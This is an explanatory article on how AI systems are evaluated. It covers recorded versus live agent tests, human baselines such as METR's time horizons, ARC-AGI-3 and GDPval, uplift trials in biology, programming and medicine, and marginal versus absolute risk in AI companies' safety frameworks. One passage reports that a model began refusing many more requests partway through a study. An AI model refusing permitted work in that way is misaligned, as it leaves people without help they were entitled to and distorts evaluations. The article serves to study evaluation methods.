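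A recorded test can overrate an agent because it undoes every error before the next step. It can also underrate an agent because it counts any departure from the recording as an error, even if there are several good ways to book a flight. These effects can reverse the ranking of two agents. The following example uses invented numbers for two web agents on 10-step tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
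| Steps that match the recording | 95% | 98% |
| Tasks in which every step matches | 60% | 82% |
| Departures that ruin the task | One in five | All |
| Tasks completed live | 90% | 82% |

Agent B does better on the recorded test by either measure, but agent A completes more tasks because most of its departures are different ways of reaching the same goal.

Recorded traffic adds another problem in driving tests because it can't react to the agent. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind keeps coming and may appear to hit it. The agent may also never face the situations that matter most. In the kart game, testing the clone on more of the human's laps would probably have missed its main weakness, since those laps hardly showed how to recover from an error.

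Conversations have the same problem, because a recorded user's messages respond to what a different assistant wrote. If the new assistant asks which city the user means, the next message in the recording won't contain the answer. Recorded tests also hide misunderstandings that persist. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the user at each of 20 replies and never notices, so every later reply is wrong too. In a recorded test with a correct history before each reply, it scores 98%. In live conversations, only 81% of its replies are right on average.

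The two kinds of test differ less when little of the agent's input depends on its earlier output. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. When they always gave it the correct previous letter in training, it got 83.6% of letters right. DAgger raised this only to 85.5%, because most of the information came from the image of the letter.

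Live tests cost more, and because websites and users change, two agents may not face equally hard tasks. A live score also doesn't show where an agent went wrong. To find out, evaluators can have a person take over halfway through some of the agent's runs. Suppose the agent completes 60% of tasks, a person who takes over halfway completes 65%, and a person who works from the start completes 95%. Of the 35 points between the agent and the person who works from the start, 30 are due to the position the agent has reached by halfway, and 5 to what it does afterwards.

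## Choosing a human baseline for an AI system

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks looks poor next to a person who completes 95% of them, but good next to one who completes 70%. A claim that an AI system has reached "human level" therefore depends on which people the evaluators picked, what conditions those people worked under and how their results were reduced to one number. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that human baselines are often neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. They drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to look for shortcomings in 115 existing baselines.

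### Which people, and how many

The right choice of people for a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because its aim is to measure how close AI systems are to general human abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, uses biologists who have a doctorate or similar industry experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. Ordinary adults would be a useless baseline for that benchmark because hardly any of them could do the tasks, so almost any working program would look superhuman.

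Even experts are good at only a few things. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, matched each expert's specialty to the questions, because although most of the experts have doctorates, a doctorate in chemistry is little help with an experiment in biology. A sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, illustrates how much experts' scores can vary by topic. Microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. A model that scored 65% on both would do worse than the microbiologists on modifying pathogens but better on delivery mechanisms.

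Testing more people makes their average score more precise, but it also tends to raise the best score. Suppose individual scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The average of four people is typically off by about 5 points, and the average of 100 people by about 1. The best of 10 people scores about 75, the best of 100 about 85 and the best of 1,000 about 92. "Better than the best human" therefore means little without the number of people tested. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to calculate.

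### Tools, time, pay and instructions

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But many AI systems come with tools built in. They admit that counting those tools as part of the system's intelligence is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the system performs in use.

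*TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at choosing experiments, has Claude Opus 4.8 write the code for both the experts and the AI systems, so an expert doesn't lose points for programming slowly. The experts can't use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. Before starting, they get 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field, which reduces the advantage of a model that learned much of the literature in training.

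Whether an AI system outscores human experts can depend on the time limit. Suppose the AI scores 60 after one hour and 62 after five, while experts score 40 after one hour and 75 after five. The AI is 20 points ahead on a one-hour test but 13 points behind on a five-hour test.

ABC-Bench gave its biologists up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. That works out to $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours and $200 an hour for someone who finished in one, so the fee gave them little reason to spend extra hours checking their work. The biologists were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers enforced this by taking screenshots through a freelancing platform and comparing the biologists' answers with answers from AI models.

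Under the STREAM standard, a report must state how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators motivated them. Participants who don't try hard set a low baseline, which in a safety report can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and in an advertisement can make it look better.

### From individual scores to one number

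Suppose three people and an AI system take four tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 55 |
| Ben | 30 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Chloe | 60 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| AI system | 80 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 |

An evaluator could get five different human baselines from these scores.

| Baseline | Score | AI system's lead |
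|---|---|---|
| Median person | 55 | +10 |
| Median score on each test | 57.5 | +7.5 |
| Average person | 60 | +5 |
| Best person | 75 | −10 |
| Best person on each test | 87.5 | −22.5 |

The AI system scores above the average person, below the best individual, and far below the 87.5 obtained by taking the top human score on each test. No individual scored 87.5, but a team would if it sent its best member to each test. That is a reasonable standard for a company that can hire a specialist for every job, but it is misleading for a claim about what one person can do.

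The best score on each test also benefits from luck, like any comparator chosen in hindsight. TasteVal has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. Suppose two equally good experts each average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 between attempts. The better of their two attempts averages 65.6, so an AI system as good as they are would fall 5.6 points short on average with a single attempt. If it had 10 attempts and only the best counted, it would average 75 and seem much better than the experts. ABC-Bench avoids this problem by comparing the AI's average over 10 runs with the experts' average.

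Whether AI systems have surpassed humans on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, depends on the choice of human baseline. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, nine or ten people attempted each of 120 puzzles, and an average of 4.8 solved it. The average person therefore scored at most 53%, and at least two AI systems had passed that score. But the designers had made sure that people could solve every puzzle, which suggests a human baseline of 100%. An AI system that solves 60% of the puzzles beats the average person but falls 40 points short of that baseline.

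### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR times people on a collection of mostly software tasks, runs the model several times on each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The model is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

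The people are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours.

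If the people whose times set the baseline had all been twice as fast, every task would count as half as long and every model's horizon would be halved, even though the models behaved the same. METR says its times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, because the contractors start with little context. A bug that takes a contractor two hours might take the person who wrote the code 20 minutes. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

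Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose two more people try the task above and give up, and each would have needed 16 hours to finish. The geometric mean of 2, 8, 16 and 16 is 8 hours, twice the recorded length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would have a larger effect. It would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could become 4.3 or 23.

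The growth rate is much more reliable. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same number doesn't change the doubling time.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the estimated doubling time. Suppose measured horizons grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If METR gave the long tasks to people who were twice as fast as those who did the short tasks, the later horizon should be 32 hours. That makes five doublings, or one every four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this error without more data from METR.

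Long tasks are also the hardest to time. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has to guess human times more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

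Human time is also an uneven scale for measuring AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

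The 50% threshold raises another problem, because people don't complete every task either. Suppose people complete 90% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks, while an AI system completes 80% and 40%. The system's 50% horizon is less than 16 hours, even though it is better than people at 16-hour tasks. For this reason, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI and human success rates at each task length. METR has given the human rates little weight because its contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so a low rate may show only that people gave up. Paying contractors more could therefore change the comparison even if the AI stayed the same.

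### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on the number of actions a player needs, because the designers want to measure how efficiently it learns. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score for each completed level as

(human baseline's actions / AI's actions)²

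up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and takes twice as many actions on the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 + 0.25 × (4 + 5)/15, or 55%, even though it finished the game. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

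The baseline used to be the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, since one early choice could prevent a player from matching a very short solution. The baseline is now the median person among those who completed the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. An AI that takes 20 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and scores 49% under the new one. This change and a higher limit on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point at the time.

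The median covers only people who completed the level, so on hard levels it doesn't represent a typical person. In one public game, 2 of 14 people reached the end. When the number of finishers is even, the rule uses the slower of the middle two, so the baseline for the last level is the slower of these two people. Even that person got further than the other 12. The last levels also have the greatest weight.

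ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Participants came from the general public, saw each game only once, and received a session fee plus $5 for each game they solved.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. The setups differ in what the model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed results for the previous version.

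| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model does better at its lowest effort with the adapter than at its highest effort without it. Its weaker results in the standard setup therefore seem to come mostly from losing track of its earlier reasoning, not from being unable to solve the games.

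ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard setup is the same for every developer's model, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize warns that those results measure the model and its tools together, whereas the human participants had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

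The score ignores anything that doesn't count as an action, including reasoning time and cost. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, while people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. At maximum effort in the standard setup, Astra's run over 55 games cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, so the AI was about 37 times as expensive.

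### GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses professionals' finished work as its human baseline. It includes tasks from 44 occupations, including film editing and compliance. A professional and an AI system each do the same task, and another professional from that occupation picks the better result or declares a tie, without knowing who produced which. This method can test work that has no single correct answer. Hiding the source prevents graders from simply favoring people, although the style may sometimes reveal which result came from the AI.

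In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, GPT-5.4 on 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3%. No newer GDPval score seems to be available for the leading models. An EconoTimes article (2026) notes that OpenAI gave none for GPT-6 Astra.

If ties count as wins, 50% is too low a threshold for equality. Suppose an AI and a professional are equally good and graders declare a tie on 20% of tasks. Each wins 40%, so each has a "wins or ties" score of 60%. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means the professional's work was clearly better on 15.1% of tasks, but it doesn't show how often the AI's work was clearly better.

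A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. Suppose a professional's work on four tasks is worth 5, 5, 5 and 10 points, and the AI's work is worth 6 on each. The AI wins three of the four comparisons, but the professional has the higher average, 6.25. If the fourth task is a contract that could ruin the client, the AI's 75% win rate is a poor guide to which one to hire.

The AI is compared with one professional at a time, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win half of the comparisons if there were no ties. Against the best of three professionals on each task, it would win only a quarter, because the AI and each of the three professionals would be equally likely to produce the best work.

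### Once AI systems pass the baseline

Human baselines become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks have to be longer and the people more skilled. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Spending that much makes little sense if everyone already knows the AI will win.

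A baseline also stops distinguishing between systems once they have all passed it. On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that finishes every level with half as many actions as the baseline scores 100%, and so does one that uses a tenth as many. An evaluator could find out which is better by comparing their action counts directly, without a human baseline.

The case for keeping human baselines is that AI systems have passed them mainly on tasks with answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests also included tasks that require judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch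 AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ranking the six models only against each other would not have shown that they all fell short of this standard.

Passing the human baseline can also mean little if the baseline was low. Leaving people out of a test is easier to justify once AI has beaten strong, well-paid specialists under comparable conditions than after it has beaten the average volunteer. GPT-6 Astra meets part of that standard on ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But the finishers were members of the public playing each game for the first time, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with people who are especially good at such games.

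## Comparing people with and without AI

Human baselines compare an AI system with people, but many AI systems are tools that people use. For these, it is often more useful to compare people who have the system with people who don't. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a treatment group, where AI is available, or a control group, where it isn't. The uplift is the treatment group's average result minus the control group's, and it can be negative.

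Nobody can observe how the people in the treatment group would have done without the AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the control group's result estimates how the treatment group would have done. Researchers still have to decide what the control group may use instead, because "without the AI" can mean many things.

### What the control group may use

Suppose 60% of people complete a task with a new AI model. The table compares this result with four possible control groups, using invented numbers.

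| What the control group may use | Controls who complete the task | Uplift in percentage points | Treatment rate divided by control rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50 | 6 |
| A search engine | 30% | 30 | 2 |
| Last year's AI model | 50% | 10 | 1.2 |
| A competitor's current model | 60% | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the control group, one could truthfully say that the model makes people six times as likely to succeed or that it makes no difference. The search-engine control measures what the model adds to the internet, while the last two controls measure what this release adds to the AI people already have. A control group with nothing is rarely realistic, because most people who could use the model could also use a search engine.

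Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Some control groups in these studies had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over whatever tools the control group kept. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state which technology the AI replaces and agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings.

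### Biology novices with internet access

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Two recent trials therefore gave biology tasks to novices. In both trials, the control group could use the internet but not language models, yet the two trials had very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts, who had the internet and no AI, got only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written part also had only ten novices, who alternated between working with and without AI.

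In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, using tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the novices with language models and 6.6% of the controls.

These percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the novices with language models than of the controls reached the step. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls. That difference was just short of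 statistical significance.

The type of task probably explains much of the contrast between the trials. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. A video can show how to handle a pipette but is less help with a difficult written question, so internet access may be a stronger comparator in a laboratory than in an exam.

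### Programmers who won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure. The participants were 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines, some of which run on AI. When AI was allowed, they could choose not to use it, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI.

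The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. It was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In a survey, people have to compare their work with how they imagine it would have gone without AI, and these developers misjudged that comparison.

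In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

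Some developers declined to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take 2 hours either way. The ten tasks average 2 hours with AI and 5.6 without it, so AI reduces the time by 64%. If the developer submits only the other eight, the measured effect is zero.

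This selection happens before the coin flip, so the two groups of tasks are still comparable, but the result applies only to tasks that developers are willing to do without AI. Selection after the coin flip is worse because it can make the groups differ. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the tasks they abandoned were the slow ones, the remaining control tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Tasks were also hard to time because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

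METR thinks developers' true speedup from AI is probably larger than these estimates, but it can't say by how much. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put developers off. It is considering shorter trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might volunteer. A control group with last year's AI tools would probably be easier to recruit, but the comparison would measure a year of progress in AI instead of the effect of AI.

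### Chatbots and medical decisions

Evaluators can also test the AI by itself, which gives them three results to compare. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each read about a patient's symptoms, named the medical conditions that might be relevant, and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group had a chatbot running GPT-4o, another had Llama 3, and a third had Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

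| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | More often than people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the controls did. A hospital that compared the models alone with the control group would conclude that chatbots greatly improve on what people do now. But comparing people with and without a chatbot suggests that using one makes people worse at naming relevant conditions.

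The models could identify many relevant conditions that were missing from the final answers. Given the full description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with users, they mentioned one only about 69% of the time, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, users gave incomplete information at the start of 16. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

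Bean and colleagues then replaced the human users with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did with the same chatbots. A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore have greatly overestimated how often real users name a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The team expects newer models to score higher on medical tests but doesn't know whether real users would benefit. Search engines also now often answer health questions with AI, so a control group using its normal sources today would partly be a second AI group.

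### Two radiologists as the comparator

Most uplift studies give the control group less help than the treatment group, but in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, the control group's scans got more human attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women. For the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, which is standard practice in Sweden. For the other group, AI was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and to help them spot suspicious areas.

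| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was the rate in the last row, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. But Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI support was not more than 20% worse. The upper end of the interval was 18% worse, so the trial met that standard. It would have failed with a margin of 15%, so its success depended on the permitted margin as well as on the radiologists used for comparison.

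According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. This figure depends heavily on the comparator, which was two readings per woman. For 100 women, a 44% reduction lowers the number of readings from 200 to 112. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, the comparator would be 100 readings, so the same system would increase the work by 12%. But the improvement in detection might be larger there, because a single radiologist is likely to miss more cancers than two.

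The trial also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it supports using AI with radiologists but provides no evidence about replacing both radiologists with AI.

### How uplift estimates go wrong

Controls in an AI trial may have easy access to AI, whereas controls in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose 60% of people complete a task with AI and 30% without it. If a third of the control group secretly uses AI, 40% of all controls will succeed, and the measured uplift falls from 30 percentage points to 20. Controls can also pick up AI-generated ideas from friends in the treatment group.

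Hong and colleagues guarded against this by having everyone work on study-supplied laptops and blocking language models on the controls' laptops and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 controls later admitted to using AI occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Some experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" at the end of a study, so participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay or facing other penalties.

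Developers may update a model during a study without telling anyone, and early and late participants in the treatment group then use different systems. One interviewee said that a model was refusing many more requests than it had when the team started designing its experiment. Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations can change how hard they work.

Uplift also depends on people's skill with AI, which is likely to improve. One interviewee warned that safety studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often beat the novices using them, as Bean and colleagues did with the chatbots. Uplift could therefore rise a great deal without any change in the models, as users learn to ask better questions and trust the right answers. For a safety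 decision, the model's score when working alone is a useful warning of what a more skilled user might achieve.

A finding of no uplift applies only to the tasks tested. A malicious user might choose an easier route or combine several models. Researchers can't simply rerun the study for each new model, because they need new participants each time. By the time they publish, both the model and the control group's tools may be out of date.

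### Marginal risk

AI companies use a similar subtraction to decide whether a model is safe to release. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk under some baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Like the side-effect penalties described earlier, marginal risk depends on which state of the world is the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's current model.

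If the baseline includes the latest models, it rises with every release. Suppose the annual chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1% in 2023 and each new model raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that every developer has a rule against releasing a model that adds more than 0.2 points.

| | Total risk per year | Added to the previous release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
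| Third release | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Twentieth release | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

All 20 models pass when each is compared with the previous release, even though the total risk triples. If the comparison is with 2023 instead, the third model already fails. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first kind of comparison "post-AI" and the second "pre-AI", and finds that developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they mean. Several papers call the gradual increase in risk the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

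### The case for marginal risk

The main argument for judging models by marginal risk is that holding back a model achieves little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It proposes the strictest testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and light measures for models well below them. Under this rule, a model that would need the strictest testing this year could need only light measures next year if the best closed models improve.

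Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability, but an uplift study can estimate how much a model adds to what people could already do.

A limit on total risk can also stop a careful developer because of risk a competitor created. Suppose society sets a limit of 2% per year and a careless developer has already raised the risk to 2.5%. A careful developer whose model would add only 0.01 percentage points would have to stop, while the risk stayed at 2.5%. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed historical baselines are clear and consistent but could similarly hold back companies whose competitors use weaker safeguards. It also warns that baselines that move with the market can lead to "risk creep".

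Williams and colleagues generally accept marginal risk as a measure but object to using competitors as the baseline. If a rival has released a dangerous model, a company can weaken its own safeguards without changing the risk of misuse only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Accidents are different because they usually increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot seriously harms 100 of its 100 million users each year. If another company with 100 million different users lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total rises to 200, although neither chatbot is worse than the other. The company would also need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies find hard to judge even for their own models.

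### The case for absolute thresholds

The public is exposed to the combined risk from all companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk that remains after safety measures with limits set in advance. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline regulator letting a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

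Judging responsibility by marginal risk can also leave no one responsible for a harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mining company can say that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, since the other four would have caused the disease anyway. Each company's marginal risk is zero, even though the worker dies. Some courts would hold every company liable.

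The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that the marginal risk from each leading AI developer isn't small, because there are only three to ten of them. If they share the total risk equally, each contributes between a tenth and a third of it. For a total risk of 10%, that is 1% to 3.3% per developer.

An absolute threshold needs an estimate of the total risk, which nobody can calculate reliably, and someone has to decide who must stop when the total is too high. A baseline with a fixed date avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can still use uplift studies to measure the difference from it, but the baseline doesn't rise with each release. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risks uses such a baseline. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the "tools available in 2021".

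This baseline will become harder to test. Researchers need controls who work as people did in 2021, and METR has already struggled to find programmers willing to work without AI. Controls who have learned to rely on AI may also do worse without it than people did in 2021, which would exaggerate the uplift.

### What safety frameworks and the EU Code allow

Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six of the 13 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. (Anthropic has since published a new version of its framework.)

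| Company | What the framework compares | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer that reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, under several conditions |
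| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | May adjust its security level |
| Meta | The world without this particular model | The model is over the critical threshold only if the threat depends on it |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Considers what the model adds to them |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Model is over the threshold if it gives substantial extra help |

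Meta's test is the easiest to pass when several companies have equally dangerous models. If either of two models could help a terrorist carry out an attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one, so neither crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's conditions are more demanding. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires it to confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. If every careful company adopted this last condition, none could lower its safeguards below another's, but a single careless company could still lead them all to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

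Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Thieves would have little reason to steal such a model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models as the baseline for safety risks, such as misuse.

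The Code lets a developer forgo independent outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Among other things, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes developers know this about their own models, but a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify.

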